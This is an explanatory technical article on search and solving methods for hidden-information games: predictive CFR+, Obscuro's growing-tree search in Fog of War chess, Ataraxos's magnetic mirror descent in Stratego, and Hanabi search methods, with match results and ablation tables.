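The solver is predictive CFR+, a variant of CFR. In plain CFR, an action can accumulate a large negative regret, and the player doesn't try the action again until later positive regrets cancel that regret. CFR+ avoids this delay by resetting negative regrets to zero after every pass. The predictive version also computes its next strategy as if the next pass had already happened and produced the same regrets as the last one.

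Suppose the stored regrets are 4 for one action and 2 for another, and the last pass contributed −1 and +1 to them. CFR+ would choose the first action two-thirds of the time. The predictive version uses those same contributions as its prediction for the next pass, which gives regrets of 3 and 3, so it chooses each action half the time. The prediction affects only the strategy, and the stored regrets stay at 4 and 2 until the actual results arrive.

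Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) introduced the method in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* and tested it on 18 benchmark games. After 500 passes on Battleship and a pursuit game, it was three to six orders of magnitude closer to equilibrium than the other versions of CFR. On a poker endgame and Leduc hold'em, its guesses helped little, and a version that discounts early passes was faster. The method beat or matched the other versions on all the games that weren't poker, but this is indirect evidence for Obscuro because chess wasn't among the 18 games.

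### Growing the tree on one side

Obscuro solves the subgame and extends it at the same time, with one processor thread running CFR and two adding positions. The idea comes from Student of Games, whose *growing-tree CFR* alternates between the two. Student of Games grows a tree of public states, but almost no information is public in Fog of War chess, so Obscuro grows the game tree itself.

To choose where to extend, the program plays down the tree from the start of the subgame until it reaches a leaf. One player explores on the way down and the other follows the current CFR strategy. They swap roles after each expansion. At each infoset, the exploring player does one of two things with equal probability. She picks at random among the actions that her current strategy sometimes plays, or she takes the action a with the highest value of

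Q(I, a) = u(I, a) + C · σ(I, a) · √N(I) / (1 + N(I, a)).

Here u(I, a) is the action's current value, σ(I, a) measures how much that value has varied over earlier visits, N(I) is the number of visits to the infoset, N(I, a) is the number of times exploration chose the action, and C is 1. Suppose that in 100 visits, exploration has chosen one action 91 times and another 9 times. The first has a value of 0.3 and a variation of 0.1, and the second has a value of 0.1 and a variation of 0.5. Their scores are about 0.31 and 0.6, so the program explores the second action next, although its current value is lower.

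In the original growing-tree CFR, both players explore at once, so the search spends time on positions that arise only if both make unusual moves. The one-sided version avoids these positions by letting only one player explore at a time. Suppose each player secretly chooses left or right, and both currently always choose left. The search reaches left–left and right–left when the first player explores, and left–left and left–right when the second does, but not right–right. This is harmless as long as the current strategies are an equilibrium, because verifying an equilibrium requires checking only that neither player gains by switching alone. If right–left turns out to be good for the first player, CFR will shift her strategy towards right, and the search will then reach right–right.

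Zhang and Sandholm prove that, in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies of this procedure get arbitrarily close to equilibrium given enough time. Because the game tree is finite, expansion eventually stops, and CFR then solves the expanded tree. If one player's strategy still led towards an unexpanded position with some lasting probability, the other player would eventually try all her own actions on the way there while exploring, and the program would expand the position. So neither player's strategy leads to an unexpanded position, and neither can gain by deviating towards one alone. The equilibrium of the expanded tree is therefore an equilibrium of the full game.

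The theorem applies to average strategies given unlimited time, but Obscuro has limited time and does not play its average strategy. The theorem also covers only the game the program solves, which for Obscuro is the KLUSS subgame, not all of Fog of War chess.

When Obscuro expands a position, it calls Stockfish 14 once at depth 1 to get a value for every legal move, then maps the values into the range from −1 to 1, as the 2021 program did. If the position creates a new infoset, CFR needs a first strategy there. Obscuro starts with the move that Stockfish rates highest, because the usual choice of playing all moves equally often can distort the values badly. Suppose a player must recapture a queen and only one of thirty legal moves does it. Stockfish's value for the position assumes the recapture, but an even mixture would make the position look almost lost as soon as the program expanded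 it. CFR's guarantees allow any first strategy, and starting with Stockfish's top move made it converge faster in practice.

### From a strategy to a move

The proof that CFR converges applies to the average strategy over all passes, but Obscuro plays the strategy of the last pass. Zhang and Sandholm give two reasons. The search's stopping time varies a little with processor speed, so the program already mixes among its last few strategies. Researchers have also conjectured that the last strategy of predictive CFR+ converges by itself. Zhang and Sandholm found that the players could typically still gain about half a pawn, or roughly 0.08 on the program's scale, by deviating from the last strategy in the final tree.

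Whether the conjecture holds depends on whether the two players update simultaneously or in turn. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games*, ran the core rule of predictive CFR+ on a game with three actions per player and payoffs between −4 and 3. When both players updated simultaneously, the last strategies were still about 0.1 from equilibrium after 100,000 passes. When they updated in turn, the last strategies converged quickly. Obscuro updates the players in turn, so this result favours it, but the test covers only one small game. *Regret Matching+* (2023), which Zhang and Sandholm cite for the conjecture, also shows that some sequences of losses make the rule's strategies unstable.

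More recently, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) proved that the last strategy converges quickly for a modified rule, under certain conditions and with either way of updating. The proof covers games in which each player makes a single choice. Obscuro doesn't use the modified rule, and its games are trees that change during the computation, so the evidence for using the last strategy there is still the measurement of half a pawn and Obscuro's results.

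The program then removes most of the randomness from the strategy, which Zhang and Sandholm call *purification*:

- If the search ended with Resolve, Obscuro always plays the most probable move.
- If it ended with Maxmargin, the program may mix among at most three moves. Apart from the most probable one, a move qualifies only if the strategy has played it with positive probability in every pass since half of the thinking time had gone.
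- The probability of all the other moves goes to the most probable move.

For example, suppose five moves have probabilities of 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the third was missing from some of the later passes. The program drops the third and fifth moves and plays the others with probabilities of 65%, 25% and 10%. It does this to ignore moves that come and go while the solver is still adjusting.

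Purification makes a player more predictable, which mixing is meant to prevent. Zhang and Sandholm observe that an opponent who could predict a player's every move would in effect be playing ordinary chess while the player was still in the fog. Obscuro therefore keeps some randomness when it can meet all the alternate values, and gives it up only when it can't.

### A mixed opening and a bluff

After 1. c4 d5, White has two good continuations, and each works because Black can't tell which one White chose. With 2. Qa4, the queen attacks Black's king along the diagonal opened by the d-pawn. Black gets no warning and loses the king unless the next move blocks the diagonal or moves the king away. With 2. Nc3, White threatens to win the pawn on d5. Black can try to meet both threats with 2…c6, but after 3. cxd5, Black can't recapture without risking the king or the queen. Zhang and Sandholm report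 that White gains almost a full pawn on average by playing Nc3 most of the time and Qa4 occasionally.

Obscuro opens very differently from ordinary chess programs. In 10,000 games against itself, it began as White with d4 in 66.4% of games, c4 in 29.6% and e4 in only 1.9%. As Black it answered most often with Nc6, c6 or e6, and played d5 in only 0.9% of games. White scored 57.5%, compared with about 55% in ordinary chess. Obscuro chose six different first moves as White, although a single search mixes among at most three, so its searches must have produced different results from game to game.

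Ten of the 10,000 games ended within six moves a side, all because one player did not guard against this kind of queen attack. One of them was 1. c4 d5 2. Qa4 d4, after which White captured the king. Optimal play may include such a loss, even though it looks like a blunder. If Black always guarded against the queen attack, White would never need to threaten it and could gain elsewhere.

In one of the same games, White bluffed by capturing a pawn on d6 with a bishop, knowing that Black's queen could recapture. White's queen was not defending the bishop, but Black couldn't see where White's queen was. It might have been on d1, and then Black would have lost its queen by recapturing. The bluff is good only if Black has to take that possibility seriously, so the search must include a position that White knows is not the actual one.

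### Matches against people and programs

Zhang and Sandholm first played Obscuro against their 2021 program. Obscuro won 834 of 1,000 games, drew 33 and lost 133, a score of 85.1%.

They then invited human players with ratings between 1450 and 2006 on chess.com, the main site for the game. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move, the most popular time limit there. Obscuro played 117 games, of which Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 for reasons such as disconnections and opponents leaving early or clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100 and lost three.

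The last opponent, rated 2318, was ranked first on the site in August 2024. The two played 20 games at the same speed over two days, so the human had a night to study the first ten. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about once in 85 matches, so this is good evidence that Obscuro was stronger. But 20 games are too few to measure precisely how much stronger, and a true winning rate anywhere from about 56% to 94% would fit the result.

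Luck matters a great deal in Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm write that most games, including most of those against the top player, ended because one side lost material to something it couldn't see. In one of them, Obscuro was losing and sent its queen through g1, a1 and a7 to attack the enemy king, leaving its own king exposed. Black could easily have stopped this but didn't know it was happening. Obscuro also doesn't adapt to its opponents. It will take a gamble that is right against perfect play even when safer moves would beat a weaker player.

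For the matches against people, Obscuro ran on a desktop with a six-core processor. The tests between programs ran on a server, with five cores for each side and five seconds per move, not counting time spent listing the possible positions. In a sample of 1,000 of these test games, the average search depth was 10.7 moves, counting each side's moves separately. The final tree had about 1.07 million nodes in 14,404 infosets, and about 181,000 of the nodes came from the previous turn.

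### Which parts matter

Zhang and Sandholm switched parts off and played the versions against each other to see how much each part contributes. The Elo column gives the rating difference that would produce each score.

| Version | Opponent | Games | Score | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuro | 2021 program | 1,000 | 85.1% | 303 |
| Obscuro | Obscuro without purification | 1,000 | 70.2% | 149 |
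| Obscuro | Obscuro with frozen strategies, as in 1-KLSS | 1,000 | 58.0% | 56 |
| Obscuro | Obscuro with both players exploring | 10,000 | 53.3% | 23 |
| Obscuro | Obscuro with equal weights in Resolve | 10,000 | 53.3% | 23 |
| Obscuro | Obscuro with a simple evaluation | 1,000 | 81.9% | 262 |
| Obscuro with a simple evaluation | 2021 program | 10,000 | 55.0% | 35 |
| Obscuro with the first four changes undone | 2021 program | 1,000 | 72.6% | 169 |

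The last row shows that more than half of the Elo gain over the 2021 program comes from replacing linear programming and its way of extending the tree with growing-tree CFR. Unfreezing the strategies adds a moderate 56 points.

Purification is the simplest of the changes and helps most, probably because many low-probability moves in an unfinished solution are mistakes that CFR hasn't yet removed. But an opponent who studied Obscuro's games might benefit from its more predictable moves. The test doesn't measure this effect because the opponent was another copy of the program, which doesn't learn.

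The simple evaluation counts only material and the number of squares each player can see. Obscuro was much weaker with it but still beat the 2021 program, which used Stockfish's evaluation. So the search can make up for a crude evaluation, but a good evaluation adds almost as much strength as all the other improvements since 2021 combined.

More thinking time also helped, with smaller gains at longer times. Each row gives the score over 10,000 games against the same program with half as much time:

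| Seconds per move | Score | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 | 52.3% | 16 |

The gains add up to about 240 Elo points, slightly less than the difference between the two evaluations, for 256 times as much computation. Draws rose from 9% of games in the first row to 16% in the last. Knowledge-limited methods aren't guaranteed to improve this steadily. In the large games that Kubicek and colleagues tried, where a neural network was the solver, extra computation seemed to hurt the knowledge-limited version but helped the versions that covered the common-knowledge set.

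### Where the method is weak

Obscuro never has a strategy for the whole game, so there is no good way to measure how exploitable it is. The evidence comes from matches, but a program can do well in matches and still lose to an attacker trained against it, as Rubin's search program for Legends of Code and Magic did. Zhang and Sandholm did not train such an attacker against Obscuro. The closest test was the match with the top human, who had one night to prepare.

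A second weakness is in the positions that Obscuro adds at random. When the list has its average length, a sample of 256 covers about 1.5% of it, so the true position will often be missing from the subgame. In the added positions, the program assumes that the opponent knows where every piece is, so it cannot exploit her uncertainty. The sampling also ignores how likely each position is. Zhang and Sandholm suggest sampling from a model of the opponent's behaviour, which would fill the sample with more plausible positions.

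Obscuro's evaluation comes from Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, in which both players see everything. It doesn't account for a hidden attack being worth more than a visible one, or for the possibility that a player doesn't realize her king is in danger. Obscuro can correct this only within its search tree. The approach also depends on the very strong engines available for ordinary chess, and most games with hidden information have no such engine. Zhang and Sandholm propose learning an evaluation by reinforcement learning, or letting the opponent choose among continuation strategies at the leaves, as some poker programs do.

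Obscuro needs the complete list of possible positions in memory, which is feasible in Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm call Fog of War chess the largest turn-based zero-sum game, by amount of hidden information, in which a program has become superhuman. Stratego has far more hidden information, and Kubicek and colleagues describe the Stratego program Ataraxos as superhuman. Stratego's 10³³ possible setups are too many for any computer to store, so a program for that game has to sample hidden states without listing them first.

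## One strategy update from sampled hidden states

Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, samples some possible setups at each move but doesn't solve a subgame. It makes one limited change to its trained strategy, only at the infoset where it has to move, and draws its move from the updated strategy.

### Search as one more step of learning

*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory behind this. A learning algorithm produces a series of strategies, each computed from the last. Search also computes a new strategy from an existing one, called the blueprint. A search and a learning algorithm are *update-equivalent* if, for any blueprint and any infoset, the search plays each action with the same probability that the learning algorithm would give it after one step from that blueprint. A program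 with such a search plays as if its whole strategy had gone through another round of training, although it computes the new strategy only where it has to move.

The search is then as good as the learning algorithm's latest strategy. Plain CFR is a poor model for this reason, since its guarantee covers only the average over all passes. If the learning algorithm needs nothing but the value of each action, the search is simple:

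1. Sample a history from the current infoset, in proportion to how likely it is under the blueprint.
2. For each legal action, take that action in the sampled history and play on, with everyone following the blueprint. Record the result.
3. Repeat until time runs out and average the results for each action.
4. Apply the learning algorithm's update rule to the blueprint's probabilities and these averages.

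Sokota and colleagues prove that, if the rule is continuous, the outcome approaches the exact update as the number of simulated games grows. The oldest search of this kind is Monte Carlo search, which Tesauro and Galperin described in 1996. Its rule is to take the action with the best average result. That matches the learning algorithm policy iteration, which finds equilibria in two-player zero-sum games without hidden information.

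None of these steps requires the common-knowledge set. The value of an action depends on how likely each history in the infoset is and on how both players continue. The blueprint supplies the opponent's continuation, and a trained network has already learned to act without knowing the other player's pieces, so the program doesn't have to work out what the opponent would do against every setup she considers possible. The method also avoids strategy fusion, because each simulated player acts only on what she would have seen in the real game.

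### How far to move

Taking the action with the best average is risky with hidden information, as biased matching pennies showed. *Magnetic mirror descent*, the update that Ataraxos uses, therefore charges for change. Let π₀ be the current strategy at the infoset, q(a) the estimated value of action a, and ρ a fixed reference strategy, or *magnet*, such as playing all actions equally often. The new strategy is the π that maximizes

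Σ π(a) q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − β · KL(π, π₀).

The first term is the average value of playing π. KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over all actions, which is zero if the two strategies are equal and grows as they differ. So β sets the penalty for leaving the current strategy, and α sets the penalty for leaving the reference strategy. The solution has a closed form:

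π(a) ∝ [π₀(a)^β · ρ(a)^α · e^q(a)]^(1/(α+β)).

Suppose there are two moves, which the current strategy plays with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the simulations value them at 0.50 and 0.53. Let β be 0.02 and ignore the reference strategy. Each probability is then multiplied by e^(q/0.02). The second move gains a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, on the first, and the new probabilities are about 0.34 and 0.66. This is a better compromise than either keeping the old strategy or always playing the second move:

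| Probabilities | Average value | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.5090 | 0 | 0.5090 |
| 0.34 and 0.66 | 0.5197 | 0.0054 | 0.5143 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5300 | 0.0241 | 0.5059 |

If the reference strategy plays both moves equally often, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02, the updated strategy plays the first move with probability 0.36 and the second with probability 0.64. A weaker penalty of β = 0.002 would raise the second move's probability to over 99.9%, and a stronger one of β = 0.05 would put it at 0.44. The value estimates also have to be accurate, because at β = 0.02 an error of 0.03 in the difference between the two moves' values would either cancel the whole change or double it on the logarithmic scale.

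The penalty can also prevent the overcorrection seen with 1-KLSS in the game with 100 numbers, where the blueprint plays heads with probability 0.52. Suppose the opponent's current strategy plays heads 51% of the time, so that heads earns the player −0.02 and tails earns +0.02. With β = 0.5, the update lowers heads from 0.52 to 0.50 at every number, which is an equilibrium. The updates at different numbers don't conflict because they are all parts of a single learning step for the whole strategy. But the step has to be small, and a smaller β makes it larger. With β = 0.02, heads falls to 0.13 everywhere, and an opponent who switches to always playing tails wins about 0.74 chips a game.

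### What the theory covers

The strongest guarantee is for cooperative games, where all players share the same payoff. If the blueprint gives every action a positive probability and all players update at every infoset together, a small enough step raises the team's expected score unless it leaves the strategy unchanged. This doesn't require a magnet, so α can be zero. The theorem doesn't give a bound on the step size.

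Without a magnet, the same update can fail to converge in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees too much rock shifts towards paper, the opponent then shifts towards scissors, and the strategies can keep cycling or move further from equilibrium. The magnet damps this movement. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) prove that if both players update together in a game where each makes one choice, their latest strategies converge exponentially fast, provided β is at least L²/α, where L is the largest absolute payoff. With α = 0.1 and payoffs between −1 and 1, β must be at least 10, and the distance to the solution then shrinks by about 1% or more per update.

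With a uniform magnet, the solution is the equilibrium of the game with an entropy bonus of weight α, the same bonus that made the referee's game solvable. Reducing α again brings the solution closer to a true equilibrium, but the condition on β then requires smaller steps.

The proof extends to games with many moves if the algorithm works with the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's actions. Ataraxos instead updates each infoset separately, using ordinary action values, and Sokota and colleagues supported that version only with experiments. It converged in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and a 2×2 version of Dark Hex, and approached equilibrium about as well as CFR. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar later proved, in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024), that the best strategy produced during a run of a related method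 converges to an equilibrium of the game with a penalty. According to Kubicek and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Fivos Kalogiannis and Gabriele Farina gives convergence guarantees for strategies defined infoset by infoset.

These results are for many exact updates, but a search makes only one, from sampled values. Sokota and colleagues tested the search on two small games with almost no public information, 3×3 Dark Hex and noughts and crosses with hidden marks. The blueprint played at random, and the search tracked the hidden state with only ten guesses. To measure exploitability, on a scale from 0 to 100, they trained an attacker against each program for 10 million steps. Search lowered exploitability from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex and from 78 to 50 in the other game. This is a clear improvement on a very bad blueprint, but a network trained for 10 million steps with magnetic mirror descent scored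 20 and 15 without search. With a better blueprint, search also tended to win more in direct matches, though Sokota and colleagues didn't report its exploitability.

### Searching with a partner

Much of the work the method builds on was done in Hanabi, a card game in which players build five coloured stacks from 1 to 5, for a top score of 25. Players can't see their own cards, so they use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about them.

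*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a search method called SPARTA. In its simple form, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. She starts with every hand she could be holding, and whenever a partner moves, she removes the hands for which the blueprint would have chosen a different move. To choose an action, she samples from the remaining hands, simulates the rest of the game for each legal action with everyone following the blueprint, and compares the average scores. She deviates from the blueprint only if another action's average is more than 0.05 points higher.

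If both players do this independently, each rules out hands by assuming that the other followed the blueprint, which is no longer true. Lerer and colleagues found that this version played badly. In their joint version, the players agree beforehand on the blueprint and the search procedure, including its random numbers, so each player can rerun her partner's search to interpret the partner's move. Because she doesn't know what her partner saw, both players have to run the search for every possibility consistent with the public information. Early in a two-player game, there can be nearly ten million possibilities.

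So joint search brings back the computation that the public state required. To limit it, the players agree on a maximum number of possibilities and follow the blueprint when a search would exceed it. They can also delay the computation until later hints have shortened the list. With a limit of 10,000, they could search on 86% of turns, but this took about 1,000 times as many simulated games as search by one player. The strongest blueprint scored 24.08, which rose to 24.53 with search by one player and 24.61 with joint search. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1% and 75.5%, respectively. Lerer and colleagues prove that neither version can do worse than the blueprint, except for an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations.

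Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the exact list of possible hands with a belief model that generates a hand card by card. They also stopped each simulated game after a fixed number of moves, often 16, and used the blueprint's estimate of the remaining score. In ordinary Hanabi, Learned Belief Search scored 24.48 and took 47 seconds per game, while SPARTA with the same blueprint scored 24.52 and took 215 seconds. With six cards per hand, SPARTA took 1,747 seconds and Learned Belief Search took 42. With seven, SPARTA ran out of memory, while Learned Belief Search raised the blueprint's score from 23.67 to 24.26.

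The score still fell from 24.48 to 24.34 when both players searched, because the belief model had learned only from games without search. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) instead retrained the players' network slightly at each move. Both players could search, but the method still depended on public beliefs.

A limited update solves much of this problem without an agreement. If neither player moves far from the blueprint, a belief model trained on the blueprint stays nearly right. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had already added a penalty of this kind to SPARTA, to keep a program close to the way people play Hanabi. It found that the program scored much higher while predicting human moves at least as well as before. Sokota and colleagues recognized this as a mirror descent update, with the improvement theorem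 that comes with it, and ran it for both players. The blueprints in this comparison all scored about 24.24 on their own:

| Search in five-card Hanabi | Players searching | Beliefs | Seconds per move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA | One | Exact | 3 | 24.57 |
| SPARTA | Both | Exact | 450 | 24.61 |
| Retraining at each move | Both | Exact | 180 | 24.62 |
| SPARTA with a belief model | One | Learned | 1 | 24.52 |
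| Mirror descent | Both | Learned | 2 | 24.62 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03, so the best three methods performed about equally, but mirror descent used about a hundredth of the time. In the seven-card game it scored 24.28 in two seconds per move, ahead of the 24.18 that retraining for both players reached in 310 seconds. As the theory suggests, very small steps gained little in this game, while steps beyond a certain size moved the players so far from the blueprint that their beliefs became inaccurate and search could make play worse.

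### Stratego without search

The leading Stratego program was DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues presented in 2022. It learned by playing itself and used almost no search during games. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its network has separate outputs for the value of a position, the initial setup, the choice of piece and the choice of destination. Like magnetic mirror descent, its training method penalizes departures from a reference strategy.

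DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that counted in its evaluation on the Gravon website in April 2022, ranking third. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of the DeepNash paper, expected it to do very well at the World Championship too. Sokota and colleagues give reasons to discount the Gravon result. Most players had left the site by then, and the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players. The opponents didn't know that they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it again in the next game. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues offered to arrange a match between DeepNash and Ataraxos, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

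### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos has three networks. One places its 40 pieces before the game, one chooses its moves, and one predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. The first two learn together from the results of games that the program plays against itself, starting from the setup network's placements.

During training, Ataraxos applies the two penalties of magnetic mirror descent, gradually weakening the pull towards the reference strategy and making smaller updates, in line with the theory's relation between α and β. Strong penalties and large updates bring fast progress at first, but both have to shrink later for the strategy to approach equilibrium. For moves, the reference strategy picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The program stayed weak when Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too slowly. Weakening it too fast made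 the program improve quickly and then stop mixing its moves, which left it unable to learn much more and often easy to exploit.

A second saving came from training the move network only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, at most a quarter of the total. This made each round of training about two and a half times as fast. It also improved the final playing strength, though Sokota and colleagues can't yet explain why.

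The belief network trains on games between copies of the finished program, where the true type of every piece is known. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, taking account of its earlier predictions, so that its samples are complete and consistent setups. It learns only how Ataraxos would play those pieces, and people play differently. To help it with unfamiliar positions, Sokota and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

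| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The cost of DeepNash is a rough estimate because its training time comes from one author's memory. Comparing the number of games is more reliable, and it shows that faster hardware and software explain only part of the saving. The software includes a Stratego simulator that Sokota and colleagues wrote for graphics processors, which handles millions of moves per second.

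### How Ataraxos searches

On each turn, Ataraxos:

1. samples about 1,000/m setups for the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network, where m is the number of its legal moves
2. tries every legal move against every sampled setup and continues each of these games to a depth of 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides
3. has the move network estimate the result at the end of each continuation, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and averages the estimates for each legal move
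4. applies one step of magnetic mirror descent, with α = 0.002 and β = 0.02, and draws its move from the new probabilities.

With 25 legal moves, for example, Ataraxos would sample 40 setups. The whole procedure takes about 1.26 seconds on one H100. Ataraxos gets its own setup directly from the setup network, without searching.

The step is large. For α = 0.002, the convergence theorem would need a β of at least 500, because it covers updates that the algorithm repeats indefinitely. Ataraxos makes one update, and Sokota and colleagues give two reasons why it can be larger than the updates in training. The update changes the strategy at only one infoset, whereas a network update also affects other positions, and it uses far more simulation per decision, so the values are more accurate. The evidence that 0.02 is a good choice comes from tests.

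| Version of the search | β | α | Depth | Simulations | Seconds per move | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | – | – | – | 0.004 | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| Full search, as in the match | 0.02 | 0.002 | 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| Shallower | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 2189 (2165–2215) |
| Fewer simulations | 0.02 | 0.002 | 40 | 200 | 0.50 | 2189 (2164–2216) |
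| Shallower, fewer simulations | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 200 | 0.26 | 2169 (2153–2186) |
| No pull towards the reference strategy | 0.02 | 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2174 (2138–2215) |
| Smaller step | 0.05 | 0.002 | 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2160 (2124–2201) |
| No penalty for leaving the network's strategy | 0 | 0.002 | 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 1733 (1701–1761) |
| Uniform belief | 0.02 | 0.002 | 40 | 1,000 | 1.07 | 2148 (2108–2188) |

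Search adds 123 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the network alone. Even the cheapest version in the table adds 74.

Removing the penalty for leaving the network's strategy lowers performance by 485 points and makes search far worse than no search. With β at zero, a difference of 0.03 between two values multiplies the odds by e^15, over three million, so the program in effect always plays the move with the highest estimate. That move is the best reply to the move network, which plays the opponent in the simulations. Sokota and colleagues explain the drop by overfitting: the search exploits quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Unsafe subgame solving fails in the same way. Here the failure occurs even with a good belief and long simulations, and the penalty prevents it.

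The uniform belief assumes that the opponent arranged and moved her pieces at random. It still accounts for the rules, so a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb, but it ignores what her choices suggest. Search with this belief scored 70 points less than with the belief network and 53 more than no search. The 70-point gap is somewhat uncertain because the intervals for 2148 and 2218 overlap slightly. Removing the reference strategy lowered the score by 44 points, a result that needs the same caution. Sokota and colleagues also warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, because the randomness of good play can compress the differences between players.

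### Matches against the best human players

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships in Stratego and has spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks, for $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

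If Ataraxos and Niemeijer had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decided games in about one series out of 3,900. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer was learning, but that should have helped him. The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos is better than the best human. It is somewhat weaker evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit, because one person can't search for weaknesses in three weeks as thoroughly as a trained attacker. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 World Championship.

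Players who studied its games found its pieces unusually hard to identify. It uses some bluffs less often than people do, but it also uses bluffs that people consider far too risky. It keeps its Scouts longer than people do, and in the opening it will accept a draw when playing on would favour the opponent.

These games don't show how much search contributed, because Ataraxos used it in all of them. Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player, gives a direct comparison. The belief network wasn't ready when those matches began, so the move network first played without search:

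| Opponent (world ranking) | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

Each series had 50 games, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be luck. But the second series was harder for the program, because Niemeijer had already seen 50 games with the same setup network and a similar style of play. The 12-percentage-point improvement is consistent with the Elo gains in the larger game.

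### Partners and teams

Sokota and colleagues used the same design for Hanabi with two to five players, and varied how many of them searched. The scores are averages over 10,000 games:

| Players | No search | One player searches | All search | Perfect games, no search | Perfect games, all search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 24.614 | 24.654 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.612 | 24.780 | 24.863 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
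| 4 | 24.466 | 24.683 | 24.852 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 23.485 | 24.008 | 24.410 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

The score rose with every additional player who searched, whereas in Learned Belief Search a second searching player had lowered it. With five players, SPARTA-style joint search would have to cover a vast number of possible deals. Here each player samples only her own hand, and the players don't need to agree about each other's searches. All four results were the best so far for their versions of the game. The two-player result took about a hundredth of the computation used for the previous record. Training on a single graphics processor took two days for each strategy network and one day for each belief network.

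In dou dizhu, two peasants play as a team against a landlord without seeing each other's cards. None of the theorems above covers a game like this, but search still improved play. Playing each role in turn, Ataraxos with search scored 0.107 points per deal against its own network without search, with a standard error of 0.012. Against PerfectDou, previously the strongest program, it scored 0.199 with search and 0.152 without. Search helped the peasants more than the landlord, which Sokota and colleagues take as a sign that it improves the peasants' teamwork. But in games against its own network, search added about 0.12 points for the peasants and 0.10 for the landlord, a difference well within the margin of error.

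### The limit of a single update

A search that imitates one update can't use unlimited thinking time well. More simulations make the move values more accurate, but the program still takes only one step. In the Stratego tests, five times as many simulations at four times the depth added only 49 Elo points. A larger step doesn't help either, because the penalty that limits the gain also keeps the program from overfitting to its own network.

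Sokota and colleagues call this the main limitation of their search, and suggest borrowing ideas from knowledge-limited subgame solving so that the strategy could keep improving with more computation. Kubicek and colleagues add that the step size limits how much an update can help or harm, though even a single update can make a strategy more exploitable in the worst case. In their matches, programs that trained for many steps during play gained more than programs that trained for only one.

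## Training further during play, and searching in a learned model

A program that makes a single update at each move, as Ataraxos does, soon stops benefiting from more thinking time. It could instead copy its network, train the copy on games that start from the current situation, choose a move with the copy and then discard it. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* tested this on Hanabi and on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In Ms. Pac-Man, a network about a fifth of the way through its training scored 1,880 points. Another 800,000 steps of ordinary training raised that to only 1,920, but the same number of steps spent training from positions that came up in play raised it to 5,510. In Hanabi, training for one player took 69 seconds per move to look one move ahead and only 88 seconds to look three moves ahead.

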